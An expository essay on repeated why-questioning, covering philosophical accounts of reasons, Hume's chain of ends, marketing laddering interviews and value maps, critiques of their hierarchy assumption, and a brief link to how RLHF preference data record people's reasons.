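# Repeated why-questioning and the reasons people give for their values

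## The chain of why-questions and three meanings of "the reason"

Repeated why-questioning means asking people why something matters to them, then asking "why?" of each answer. Therapists, interviewers and market researchers do this, and some AI systems now do too. Market researchers have a formal version called laddering, which traces a person's liking for a product to a personal value. The usual hope is that later answers will come closer than the first to what the person really cares about.

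In an invented example, Ruth decides not to install her supermarket's loyalty app, and a friend asks why. Ruth says she cares about her privacy. The friend asks why privacy matters, and Ruth says she wants control over who knows what about her. When the friend asks why control matters, Ruth says that without it she would not be free. The friend asks why once more, and Ruth has nothing to add. The friend now has to decide how much that last answer explains. Ruth may have decided against the app because she cares about freedom, or she may have first thought of freedom while answering the questions.

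A value is something that a person treats as worth having or protecting across many situations, as Ruth does with privacy; not wanting one particular app is only a preference. A why-chain is a series of answers that someone gets by asking "why?" of each previous answer. Each answer is a rung, and the last is the top rung. A rationale is a written or spoken reason that someone gives for a judgement. "I care about my privacy" is Ruth's rationale for refusing the app, and her friend's repeated questions about it produce the why-chain.

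### Operative, justifying and endorsed reasons

Much of the trouble comes from the word "reason", which has several meanings in ordinary speech. A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a choice, whether or not it moved the person, while an operative reason is one that in fact produced the choice or attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which does not count in favour of it, at least for her as minister.

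An endorsed reason is one that the person accepts as their own on reflection, whatever first moved them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives the fullest account of this in *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 lectures. In her view, people can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. If the desire survives that scrutiny, they have a reason; otherwise they have only an impulse. *Kantians Desire* notes that many philosophers who otherwise sympathise with Korsgaard dislike this image of "backing up" from one's own desires. But the definition assumes only that people can accept or disown a reason after thinking about it, which they plainly can.

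Ruth's final answer, freedom, can be true in one of these senses and false in another. If she refused only because the sign-up form was long and she was in a hurry, freedom was not her operative reason. It may still be a justifying reason, if a shop that logs every purchase does gain some hold over its customers, and it is an endorsed reason if Ruth stands by it after thinking about it. Or suppose she refused because she falsely believed that the app listens through the phone's microphone. That belief was her operative reason, but it does not justify her refusal. Or perhaps she wanted to look careful in front of her friend, an operative reason that she might disown as soon as she noticed it.

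People can also have a good reason to do something but do it for a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who hoovers early in the morning, knowing that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. This person may regard both facts as reasons to hoover early but act on only one of them. Donald Davidson made cases like this central to an influential 1963 argument that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. If he is right, saying which reason someone acted on is a claim about causes, so the early hooverer could sincerely cite a reason they had and be mistaken that it caused them to hoover.

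Sometimes there is no such reason to find. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the case to separate what moves a person from what explains the action. The supposed infidelity moves Othello, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. The two are closely related in his case, but they differ more when implicit biases are involved. The philosophical text *stage setting* points out that people will hardly accept such biases as reasons for which they act, although the biases may be part of the explanation. Someone who asks why is asking for a consideration. If a bias or a habit produced the action, the true answer may be "no reason that I know of", and a person who offers a better one has to draw it from another source.

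### Hume's chain and the places where a chain can end

David Hume gave an example of a chain of why-questions in the first appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If he is asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, he cannot give any reason. "This is an ultimate end," Hume writes, "and is never referred to any other object." Hume used the example to show that people can use reason only to work out how to get what they want, and that the wanting itself comes from sentiment. One thing cannot always be desired for the sake of another, so something "must be desirable on its own account".

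This is a thought experiment, and Hume adds a complication that should trouble anyone who runs real interviews. When asked why he desires health, the man might equally reply that he needs it for his work, that he works to get money, and that he wants money because it is the instrument of pleasure. Two chains can therefore start from the same answer and end in different places, and an interviewer who heard only one would not know that the other existed. Hume's steps are also cleaner than most, since each thing is a means to the next. Ruth's second answer may only restate her first, because control over who knows what about her is arguably just what privacy is. Her step from control to freedom, however, is a claim about what control is good for, so "why?" meant different things at different steps.

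An ultimate end may still be open to criticism. Adrian Piper argues in *Hume on Rational Final Ends* that some final ends, such as spending one's evenings howling at the moon, seem plainly irrational, and that a theory of rationality which judges only how efficiently people pursue their ends cannot explain why. The end a man names may also not be the one that moves him. In the next appendix, Hume writes that our main motive is often "concealed from ourselves" because we are vain and like to suppose that a better motive was stronger. A man grieving for a friend who was also his patron may flatter himself that all his grief is generous. But Hume also distrusts elaborate theories of hidden motives, and thinks the simplest and most obvious cause of a passion is probably the true one.

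Hume simply rules out a chain of reasons that goes on forever. Ancient sceptics included it among three possibilities that they used against anyone who claimed to have proved something: a chain can stop at a claim with no further support, circle back to a claim already used, or continue without end. Each option has defenders in the theory of knowledge. Foundationalists accept stopping points, coherentists accept beliefs that support each other, and infinitists accept the endless chain. Ruth's chain could go any of these ways. She stopped at freedom, but she might have said that freedom matters because an unfree person cannot keep anything private, which would make the chain circular. That need not be a fault, since two values can support each other.

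The three possibilities concern which reasons support which. An actual conversation always ends, even if the reasons do not, so a record of it cannot show that there were no further reasons. Korsgaard's example of a lawyer shows how hard it is to find a principled place to stop. The lawyer could secretly destroy a valid will, and much-needed money would then go to medical research. She disapproves of the idea and asks whether her disapproval is a reason to hold back. She decides that it is not, because she disapproves of injustice only for the harm it usually does, and this act would be useful in every way. Usefulness now looks like her reason, but she can also ask whether usefulness is a reason to act, and so far nothing prevents her. Korsgaard's own answer is that reflection ends in a practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself". The familiar final answer of this type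 is "I couldn't live with myself if I did that."

Whatever the right theory is, people fall silent when they reach such a point, but also when they are tired, embarrassed at how grand their last answer sounded, out of words, or starting to find the question silly. Sometimes the questioner gives up first. Silence fits all of these cases equally well, so it is poor evidence that anyone has found a foundation. Further answers are not much more informative. Ruth could have added that freedom matters for the sake of dignity, but her friend would have learned nothing more about why the app stayed off her phone.

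The term "foundational reason", meaning a reason that rests on no further reason, is also ambiguous in these three ways. Freedom might be the deepest consideration that moved Ruth, the consideration that the case for her choice ultimately rests on, or something she accepts without wanting any further reason. It could easily be only the last of these.

### Four accounts of a top rung

Ruth said "freedom", and at least four accounts of that answer compete:

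- Ruth had access to an existing reason. A concern for freedom was already at work when she refused the app, and the questions led her to notice it and report it.
- Ruth confabulated. Confabulation is sincerely giving an explanation of oneself that does not draw on what actually happened in one's mind. She found an answer that made sense of her refusal and took it for a memory of her motive.
- The questions changed her. Freedom had nothing to do with the app last week, but in the course of answering she came to connect the two, and from now on the connection is real.
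- Ruth's answer was a demand effect, a change in what people say that comes from what they think the questioner wants or expects. Her friend kept asking, evidently hoping for something deep, and she supplied it.

All four can produce the same word in the same tone of voice, so telling them apart requires other evidence. If Ruth had access to an existing reason, a concern for freedom should show up in choices she made before anyone questioned her. If the questions changed her, it should show up only afterwards. A demand effect should vary with who is asking and what they seem to want. Confabulation is harder to detect because a confabulated answer can be fluent, stable and even reasonable, so researchers have to design experiments in which they know something about the choice that the chooser does not.

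Different accounts can also be true of different answers in the chain. Ruth may have been reporting a real motive when she said "privacy" and improvising by the time she got to "freedom", so good evidence that the first answer was her real motive would not show that the last one was. Which account is true also matters differently to different questioners. A therapist may be content if the questions changed Ruth, since an endorsed reason that she goes on to live by is worth having. Someone who wants to predict whether she will install the next app needs to know her operative reason. Korsgaard expects reflection to change people's attitudes. She finds it almost inconceivable that the lawyer's disapproval would be unaffected once the lawyer believed that it was poorly grounded in this case. Her argument is not empirical, but it gives some reason to take the third account seriously before looking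 at any data.

### Where AI training comes in

This matters to AI developers because they train models on human judgements, and sometimes on people's reasons for them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect preference labels, which record which of two AI responses a person judged better, and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. The reward model should give the preferred response the higher score, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the usual formula, if responses A and B get scores R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)), so equal scores give 50% and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Finally,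 developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores, while limiting how far it can drift from its starting point. Preference labels don't include people's reasons, so some datasets add them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators judged each of more than 40,000 samples and justified every choice in one or two sentences. Language models can also supply reasons. In *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), a model first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, then uses that text to choose between them.

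The reason a person gives for a choice may not be why they made it. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot drives over off-road terrain. For each pair, the annotator picked the better drive and selected reason tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", and the reward model learned to predict both the choice and the tags. The paper describes the tags as explaining why a behaviour is preferred, which is the operative sense. The robot succeeded in 77.5% of runs when the learned human reward was added to the ordinary task reward, against 67.5% with the task reward alone. That comparison tests the human reward as a whole, so it doesn't show what the tags contributed. Even a clear benefit from the tags would not show that they were operative reasons,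 because a tag that names a real merit of the better drive could help the reward model even if the annotator chose on a hunch.

The labels raise related doubts before anyone asks for a reason. Lambert lists as open questions whether repetitive labelling shifts the labellers' preferences, and whether professional annotators who have instructions about what to prefer follow them or their own values.

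## How a laddering interview is run

Market researchers have written rules for producing why-chains, but they borrowed the technique from clinical psychology, where it was originally used to find out which of a person's ideas about themselves would be hardest to change.

### Kelly's constructs and Hinkle's ladders

In 1955 the American psychologist George Kelly published a theory that people make sense of their world through personal constructs, which are contrasts such as "tall versus short". Each construct has two ends, or poles, and covers only some things. Korenini notes in *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD* that "tall versus short" works for people and objects but not for the weather. To find a client's constructs, Kelly would take three people the client knew and ask how two of them were alike and different from the third.

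Dennis Hinkle wrote his 1965 dissertation under Kelly. According to a story repeated in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Hinkle's theory of construct implications*, Hinkle complained that Kelly had never made clear what a construct was, and Kelly told him to go away and sort it out. Hinkle proposed that a construct gets its meaning from what it implies and what implies it. For example, I might have to revise many more of my other opinions of myself if I stopped thinking of myself as honest than if I stopped thinking of myself as tidy. Hinkle expected the more abstract constructs to have more implications and so to resist change more, and he needed a way to find them.

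He had people compare themselves with two others they knew until he had ten constructs. For each one he asked which pole they would rather be described by, and why. The reason gave him a new construct, and he asked the same two questions about that, continuing until the person had no further answer. In *laddering*, Fransella (1999) describes a client who preferred being reserved to being emotional because a reserved person could be relaxed. Fransella, a psychologist who had used the method since the late 1960s, would then ask what happens "whereas if you are emotional", because she found that she learned most about what a client meant from the opposites. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering* gives an example from Stojnov and colleagues, who laddered "war versus peace" with Serbs in 1997. One of the constructs they obtained was "surviving versus being slaughtered".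 An interviewer who wrote down only "surviving" would have missed that these people thought the alternative to war was being slaughtered.

Hinkle then paired the constructs and asked which one the person would rather stay the same on, if they had to change on the other. People generally chose to stay the same on the laddered constructs, as he had predicted. However, in *Modeling hierarchical relationships in Hinkle's implications grid data*, Bell, Caputi and Miller (2016) reanalysed data from his 28 participants and doubt that the laddered constructs were really the higher ones. Even if Hinkle was right, his results are evidence about the reasons people endorse. He was not trying to explain why anyone had made a particular choice.

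### From a flavoured chip to self-esteem

In 1982 the marketing scholar Jonathan Gutman proposed that people choose products as means to ends. Reynolds and Gutman (1988) combined this idea with Hinkle's questions in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*. They sort answers into three levels, known as A-C-V. Attributes are features of the product, consequences are what those features do for the buyer, and values are the personal ends that the consequences serve. Some researchers divide each level in two. *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory* (Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, 2006) describes a version in which price is a concrete attribute and style is an abstract one. In this version, ambition is an instrumental value because it leads to a terminal value such as prosperity.

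The interviewer starts by telling respondents that there are no right or wrong answers, and that some of the questions may seem obvious or even stupid. The interviewer then uses Kelly's triads, with brands in place of people. Reynolds and Gutman's running example is the wine cooler, a light bottled drink made with wine. Respondents see five groups of three coolers and, for each group, name an important way in which two are alike and differ from the third. The interviewer can also ask why someone prefers their favourite brand to their second favourite, or describe an occasion for using the product. In a study of convenience restaurants, triads alone produced distinctions that weren't useful, like hamburgers versus chicken. The researchers got more useful answers when they asked people to compare the same restaurants for a particular occasion, such as a mother stopping for lunch with her children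 on the way home from the shops.

Most people can name only ten or twelve distinctions for a type of product. The interviewer picks some of them, or has the respondent rate their importance, and asks which pole of each distinction the respondent prefers. The preferred pole is the bottom rung, and from there the interviewer asks the standard question, "Why is that important to you?"

One woman in a study of salty snacks began with a flavoured chip. It had a strong taste, so she ate less of it. Eating less kept her from getting fat, which gave her a better figure, and that mattered for her self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman code the first two rungs as attributes, the next three as consequences and self-esteem as a value.

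These steps are different kinds of claim. The step about strong taste describes the chips. The step about eating fewer of them describes her behaviour, and a researcher could check it by counting chips. "Better figure" adds little to "don't get fat". The step to self-esteem is about what her figure means to her, and only she can report on that. Every step could be true and the ladder could still fail to explain why she buys flavoured chips, since she may buy them because they are nicer. Reynolds and Gutman credit the technique with causing her "to think critically about the connections" between the product and her motives, so she may have made some of those connections for the first time in the interview.

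Hinkle stopped when people ran out of answers, but marketing interviewers try to reach a value. Reynolds and Gutman advise leaving a ladder that has gone on for some time "without closure to a higher level" and perhaps coming back to it later. A ladder that ends at "self-esteem" therefore counts as finished and one that ends at "I eat less" does not, although both respondents may have said all they had to say. In a typical interview of 60 to 75 minutes, about three-quarters of respondents produce two or three ladders, and the rest can't produce more than one.

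### When the respondent has no answer

Reynolds and Gutman make a claim about operative reasons when they say that an involved and caring interviewer can get below people's surface reasons and rationalisations to more fundamental reasons for what they think and do. They also acknowledge two common problems. Respondents often have no ready answer because they have never thought about the question, and as the questions become more personal, people start to evade them by restating an earlier answer, saying "I don't know", falling silent, talking around the subject or criticising the interview. Fransella has also seen people go off at a tangent to stop the questions. The Association for Qualitative Research (AQR) warns in its glossary entry *Laddering* that the technique can be "very intrusive and stressful".

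The 1988 article prints six transcripts to show how an interviewer can get past replies such as "I just like it", "I just order them" and "No particular reason". In all six, the respondent at some point can't give a reason, but the interviewer carries on and gets a ladder that ends in a value. How strong these ladders are as evidence depends a good deal on the technique the interviewer uses.

The most convincing follow-up questions ask about something definite. A respondent who likes coolers at parties doesn't know what the benefit of less alcohol is, so the interviewer asks about the last time they drank one at a party. It was last weekend, and the respondent knew it would be a long night and "didn't want to get wasted". This memory could be wrong, but it is at least about a particular decision. Another man can say only that he enjoys a cooler after work. The interviewer asks what he would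 drink if he had no cooler. He says light beer, then explains that he finds it hard to stop drinking beer, falls asleep early and misses the chance to talk to his wife. I'm not sure he thinks of his marriage whenever he drinks a cooler. But he has described a difference between the two drinks that "I just like it" did not reveal, and he may well have learned it from experience.

In negative laddering, the interviewer asks why the respondent does not do the opposite. In one transcript, a respondent always buys 12-ounce bottles, "out of habit". When the interviewer asks why not 16 ounces, the respondent says that a bottle that size gets warm before it is finished, that throwing the rest away wastes money, and that looking after the family budget is their responsibility. The recorded value is responsibility to family. These are good reasons for buying the smaller bottle, but the interviewer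 asked for a case against the larger one, and most people could make such a case whether or not it had ever influenced them. Habit may have been the correct answer. The family budget might explain how the habit began, but the interviewer does not check by asking the obvious question, whether the respondent had ever bought the larger bottle and poured some away.

In the third-person probe, a kind of role play, the interviewer asks how other people might feel in the same situation. It is meant for respondents who find their own motives hard to identify or too awkward to discuss. One respondent drinks coolers at a friend's parties "just because they have them", so the interviewer asks why the friends have them. The respondent guesses that they want to impress people with an expensive drink, and that this is "probably related to their self-esteem". The summary ladder runs from "expensive" up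 to "self-esteem" but doesn't show that the respondent was talking about the friends' self-esteem. The transcript doesn't show whether the respondent was projecting, as the technique assumes, or just giving an opinion about the friends. The respondent's first answer, that the drinks were there, already explains the behaviour quite well.

For sensitive subjects, the interviewer can also reveal something personal, "typically fabricated", so that the respondent feels less inhibited by comparison. Reynolds and Gutman call this the most dangerous option. It is hard to reconcile with their instruction that the interviewer should come across as a neutral recorder, because an invented confession shows the respondent what sort of answer is welcome. The respondent may then admit something they were too embarrassed to say, or may shape an answer to match the confession. The invention also deceives the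 respondent. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues include the technique in their 2006 guide but don't mention that the personal fact is usually made up. The most common remedy, which is much milder, is to note the difficult subject and return to it later.

I can't find any way among these remedies for a respondent to establish that there is no further reason, for example that they really do buy the small bottle out of habit. The article treats "I don't know" as a block to get around. It accepts that some interviews never produce a full chain, but explains this by saying that the respondent may be inarticulate or unwilling to answer.

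Reynolds and Gutman have some evidence on whether people know what drives their preferences. They describe a statistical method that compares people's preferences among brands with how far each brand offers what is on each rung of their ladders, to find the rung that best separates the brands. People were not very good at recognising that rung, or even at telling whether they were judging by attributes, consequences or values. Reynolds and Gutman conclude that researchers should be suspicious of the self-ratings used in many attitude surveys. Ladders are self-reports too, so some of that suspicion should apply to them.

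### Soft and hard laddering

The interviews described so far use soft laddering, in which people talk fairly freely and the interviewer adapts the questions. Hard laddering uses a fixed procedure, often a paper or computer form. Respondents complete one ladder at a time, and each answer has to be more abstract than the one before. On a form, they might name a product's most important feature, then list that feature's consequences, then explain why each consequence matters.

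Hard laddering is cheaper and reduces the interviewer's influence, since no interviewer is present. But that also means nobody notices when a respondent misunderstands a question, and the form has blank boxes for higher reasons whether or not the respondent has any. CGIAR's *User guide to means end chain analysis*, written for agricultural researchers, recommends about 40 interviews for a soft study and says that hard laddering can take larger samples but captures fewer of the farmers' own categories. *Laddering in the practice of marketing research*, by Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, reports advice to choose soft laddering when respondents know either very little or a great deal about the product. It adds that even in a free interview people may invent an answer to meet the interviewer's expectations.

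It is unclear whether the two versions give the same ladders. Studies that used them to examine the structure of people's answers have reached conflicting conclusions. *A hard look at hard laddering* (Phillips and Reynolds, 2009) reviews these studies and suggests that they may conflict because some hard versions break the method's basic assumptions. Reynolds helped create the soft version, so this is not a neutral verdict. The paper also calls for more work to validate both versions.

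### From ladders to a map

An advertiser wants to know about buyers in general, so the researcher has to combine the ladders. The researcher first replaces people's words with a short list of codes. The wine-cooler example has 23: seven attributes, twelve consequences and four values. "Not too drunk", "not too tired" and "don't say dumb things" all become "avoid negatives of alcohol", because separate codes would each be too rare to show up in the results. The coder can also change what a top rung means. One respondent talks about a cooler after mowing the lawn as a treat, "like a reward for completing a chore I dislike", but the summary ladder puts "accomplishment" at the top.

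The researcher then counts how often each code leads to each other code, in a table called an implication matrix. Suppose that three people who like a certain snack give these ladders:

- Ana: strong taste → eat less → better figure → self-esteem
- Ben: strong taste → eat less → spend less → duty to family
- Cara: small bag → eat less → better figure → self-esteem

In the matrix below, the item in the row leads to the item in the column. In each cell, the number before the point counts direct links between neighbouring rungs, and the number after it counts indirect links with at least one rung in between.

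| | eat less | better figure | spend less | self-esteem | duty to family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong taste | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| small bag | 1.00 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | – |
| eat less | – | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| better figure | – | – | – | 2.00 | – |
| spend less | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

From this the researcher draws a hierarchical value map, a diagram with attributes at the bottom, values at the top and lines for the links that occur often enough to meet a cut-off. If the cut-off is two direct links, the map of the three snackers is a single line from strong taste through eating less and a better figure to self-esteem, which is Ana's ladder. Ben's duty to his family and Cara's small bag are left out. Lowering the cut-off to one restores everything, but it also adds a path from the small bag through eating less and spending less to duty to family, which none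 of the three said.

Real maps have the same problem on a larger scale. Reynolds and Gutman suggest trying cut-offs between three and five for 50 or 60 people and choosing the map that seems most informative and stable. Their own map combines 67 invented ladders about wine coolers, nine of which never reach a value, and covers 94.5% of the links in them. None of the ladders connects "crisp" with self-esteem, yet the map has a path between the two because "crisp" shares its middle rungs with "carbonation". Reynolds and Gutman point this out and tell researchers to check how often the two ends of a path occur in the same person's ladder, since the path may not match any one person's answers.

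More than thirty years later, Kilwinger and van Dam (2021) reported in *Methodological considerations on the means‐end chain analysis revisited* that there was still no agreed rule for the cut-off. They ran laddering interviews with 31 Ugandan banana farmers about where they get their planting material, then analysed the same interviews in different ways. The results depended on whether they counted every mention of a link or only the number of people who made it. If a second ladder from Ana had also linked eating less to a better figure, that link would score three by mentions and two by people. Software packages also differ in how they count links, so two researchers could publish different maps from identical interviews.

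Kilwinger and van Dam also warn against reading much into a missing link. Suppose one group of farmers says that using less pesticide saves money and protects health, and another group mentions only money. The second group may care less about health, may not know that pesticides can harm them, or may be organic farmers who never consider pesticides. The map would look the same in each case, although only the first explanation is about what the farmers value.

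## Whether laddering records a hierarchy of values or creates one

Researchers read a hierarchical value map from the bottom up, treating each item as a means to the one above it. This assumes that if A is a means to B, B is not also a means to A. The woman who bought flavoured chips wanted a better figure for her self-esteem, so the assumption rules out her also wanting self-esteem for the sake of her figure.

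If people's goals form a hierarchy, a laddering interview follows it, and the top rung is the goal that the lower ones serve. But people may instead have a semantic network, a web of associated ideas with no top or bottom. Repeatedly asking "why?" would still produce a ladder, and its top rung would only be the last answer given before the questions stopped.

### Why interviews rarely find loops

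In *Means-End Relations* (2002), the marketing scholars van Rekom and Wierenga explain that the standard interview can hardly reveal when the assumption is violated. When a respondent says that a better figure is good for her self-esteem, the interviewer asks why self-esteem matters. The interviewer doesn't ask whether self-esteem is also good for her figure, although people who feel good about themselves may well find it easier to eat less. Hard laddering rules out that answer because each rung has to be more abstract than the last. They draw on Grunert and Grunert, who argued in 1995 that laddering infers a straight line from what may be a much larger network. Grunert and Grunert had also noticed that respondents jump back and forth between abstract and concrete answers.

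Loops still turn up in people's answers. Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen (1995), in *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures*, asked 51 American students why they would want to lose weight and found a loop linking self-esteem, confidence and achievement. Van Rekom and Wierenga list others from earlier research, including one linking the right clothing, feeling good and reducing uncertainty. In a study of recycling, people wanted to avoid landfills to save the environment and to save the environment to avoid landfills. Some answers also move from the abstract to the concrete. For example, a furniture buyer may care about a brand's prestige because a prestigious brand ensures a nice colour of wood.

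The weight-loss loop is weaker evidence than it looks. Students wrote their answers on a form with up to four ladders of three boxes each. If a student went from one goal to a second and then back to the first, the coders deleted the last answer. A three-box ladder can contain no other kind of loop, so the loop on the map must come from combining ladders. One student may have wanted confidence to achieve things, and another may have wanted to achieve things to feel confident. Each student's goals could form a hierarchy, even though no single hierarchy would describe both students.

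Pieters and colleagues called their students' goals "strongly hierarchical", but their evidence is partly circular. They gave each goal an abstractness score, which is the share of its links that lead to it rather than away from it, then sorted the goals by score and found that most links ran upward. Their test statistic implies that 158 of the 192 direct links did so. But the scores came from the same links, so even random links would tend to run upward after sorting. The form also affected the scores, because nothing can follow the last box, so any goal that people tend to finish on will look abstract. Happiness scored 0.89. Self-esteem scored only 0.53, which means it led to other goals almost as often as they led to it.

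### Asking about both directions

Van Rekom and Wierenga solved this by asking about each direction separately. In their first study, 20 students from six Dutch universities ranked ten organisations they might work for and said why they preferred each one to the next. An interviewer laddered each reason until the student had no more answers. The researchers then took the eleven ideas students most often gave as ends, such as "feel fine" and "get far in your career", and used them as both the rows and the columns of a grid. This produced 110 questions, one in each direction for each of the 55 pairs of ideas. They posted the grid to 1,000 students, and 136 completed it. Students worked through one column at a time, marking whether each row was a means to that column, so they answered the two questions about a pair at different points.

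The table shows how many students agreed with each direction for five of the pairs.

| A | B | A is a means to B | B is a means to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| be motivated | perform properly | 96% | 94% |
| perform properly | feel fine | 96% | 93% |
| personal development | feel fine | 94% | 71% |
| learn something | feel fine | 90% | 42% |
| learn something | satisfaction | 93% | 38% |

Almost everyone thought that motivation and performance help each other. But most students thought that learning led to satisfaction, and only a minority thought the reverse. Van Rekom and Wierenga therefore go too far when they write that the expected asymmetry "does not hold at all", although two-way links were common.

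Totals like these could hide a hierarchy in each student if different students had different ones. The researchers therefore analysed each student's grid separately, using a measure called ρ (rho). It compares the odds that a student accepts "A is a means to B" when the student also accepts "B is a means to A" with the odds when the student rejects "B is a means to A". ρ is the logarithm of the ratio between those odds, after allowing for how often the student used each idea as a means or as an end. It is zero if the two answers are unrelated, and negative if the student is less likely to accept one direction when accepting the other, as expected if the student's values form a hierarchy. The average ρ was 1.20, which means the odds of accepting one direction were about 3.3 times as high when the student accepted the other. But students varied a great deal. Of the 126 for whom the researchers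 could calculate ρ, 70 had a positive value and 45 a negative one.

They also tested whether students had more two-way pairs than chance would produce. For each student, they generated 10,000 random grids that kept the student's number of links into and out of each idea. One student had ten two-way pairs, against an average of 8.84 in the random grids, and about 27% of those grids had ten or more. Only 10 of the 121 students whose grids allowed the test had significantly more two-way pairs than expected, and chance alone would produce at least six such students. The tendency towards two-way links was clear only when the researchers combined the results for all 121 (z = 3.22, p = 0.001).

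In the second study, 25 employees of a Dutch software house explained in interviews what they did at work and why it mattered to them. The researchers took 24 ideas from the upper half of the resulting map and divided them among three questionnaires, which 146 of 248 employees answered. The average ρ was 1.56, 1.88 and 2.30 in the three versions, so accepting one direction multiplied the odds of accepting the other by roughly five to ten. The combined test was significant in each version (z = 2.18, 2.70 and 4.62).

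If people's goals formed a strict hierarchy, there would be fewer two-way pairs than expected by chance, but both studies found more. This is good evidence against a strict hierarchy, but not evidence that people's goals have no order. The average student accepted about 81 of the 110 links, perhaps because it is easy to agree that one good thing leads to another. The random grids account for this, except for 15 students whose grids the computer could not rearrange without changing the totals. These students averaged 47 two-way pairs out of 55. Van Rekom and Wierenga see this as overwhelming symmetry, but the students may have just ticked nearly every box. The computer also could not rearrange the grid of a student who linked each idea to every idea above it and to none below, so the test would leave out anyone whose goals formed a perfect hierarchy.

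The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because the questionnaire asked only whether one thing was a means to achieve another. People can believe that A helps bring about B without wanting A for the sake of B. Someone may think that being happy is good for their career, for example, but not want to be happy in order to get promoted. This person could tick that each is a means to the other and still have a clear order of priorities.

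Both studies also left out the lower rungs. Participants did not have to say whether feeling fine is a means to working for a large company, and few would have agreed that it is. The results raise doubts about the upper rungs, which interviewers work hardest to reach, but they do not show that the whole ladder lacks direction.

### Height and importance

In the first study, students also rated the importance of each idea from 1 to 7. An idea's height on the map from the original interviews had almost no correlation with its rating (−0.09), while its number of links in the questionnaire correlated much more strongly (0.74). "Get far in your career" was on the second-highest level of the map but had the lowest rating of the eleven ideas. "Be motivated" had the most links and a high rating but was lower on the map. These correlations are rough because they rest on only eleven ideas, and the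 ratings measure which goals students endorse, not which ones would determine where they work.

In the weight-loss study, similarly, self-esteem and appearance had the most links and were in the middle of the map, while happiness and long life were at the top and had few. Van Rekom and Wierenga suggest that why-questions may tend to lead to a well-connected idea simply because so many paths go there, and that any further "why?" then has to lead away from it. If so, the higher a rung is, the more likely it is to be a product of the interview. They did not test this, but offer it as a question for future research.

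They still recommend laddering because they think it can make people conscious of motives they had not noticed. Their two studies didn't test that either. In the journal version, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (2007), they conclude more cautiously that the relations are "not necessarily hierarchical" and that researchers who use laddering should test the assumption that they are.

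### Whether the critics broke the rules

Phillips and Reynolds attribute the findings against the hierarchy to studies that broke the rules of laddering. To support this, they reclassify the content codes from published studies and reanalyse the results. Their complaint is partly fair, since van Rekom and Wierenga used a grid instead of an interview. The grid's questions are about short phrases, with no product or occasion specified, whereas a good interviewer would ask about a specific occasion, such as last weekend's party.

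But reclassifying the answers can remove the evidence in dispute. If a researcher puts self-esteem and confidence under one code, the three-part weight-loss loop shrinks to a two-way link between that code and achievement. If achievement goes under the same code, the loop disappears. Kilwinger and van Dam coded Ugandan banana farmers' answers in two ways, either keeping contrasts such as "dark peel" and "light peel" apart or combining them as "peel colour". Combining the codes added some information and removed some. For research on how people evaluate products, they recommend narrow codes and counting the people who make each link. For research on why people value products, they recommend broad codes and counting every mention. This advice is sensible, but it means that a map of people's values partly reflects the analyst's decision to look for values.

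The top of the ladder also depends on the version of the method. McDonald, Thyne and McMorland, writing about research on tourists, point out that hard and soft laddering have different conventions for establishing a person's terminal value.

The defence would be more convincing if it rested on a test that the hierarchy could fail. When every question asks for a higher goal, we should expect the answers to form an upward ladder whether or not the person's goals were already in that order. A fairer test would keep the product and the occasion, as Phillips and Reynolds would presumably want, but would also ask about the reverse direction. It would ask which goal the person wants for the sake of the other, because asking only which leads to the other would repeat the weakness of the grid.

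Sørensen and Askegaard make a more basic criticism, that laddering interviews collect socially acceptable rationales. On this view, it may not matter much whether people store their goals as a hierarchy or as a network, because a respondent who has to justify a purchase will look for a reason the interviewer will accept. This could explain why the same few values appear in such different studies. Self-esteem is at the top of both the ladder about flavoured chips and an airline passenger's ladder that Van Rekom and Wierenga quote, which starts with the type of aircraft and passes through legroom, comfort and getting more done. But self-esteem may appear in both simply because it matters to people in many parts of their lives. The ladders alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a widely shared value and a widely accepted justification would produce the same answers.

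### Why-questions as a laboratory treatment

Psychologists have also used why-chains to change how people think. In *The influence of abstract and concrete mindsets*, Freitas, Gollwitzer and Trope (2004) had people answer successive why-questions to put them in an abstract mindset, in which they would consider why an activity is done rather than how. They predicted that this would draw people's attention to how a situation might affect someone else's long-term aims. Laddering interviewers ask much the same questions but treat the abstract answers as a discovery about the respondent rather than an effect of the questioning.

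Work on abstract mindsets is closely tied to construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or socially distant from themselves. The theory has been very influential, but its evidence was shaky. Keil (2020), in *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project*, mentioned signs of publication bias and a median sample of only 48 people. A statistical analysis of the literature in Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) found no credible evidence for the effects.

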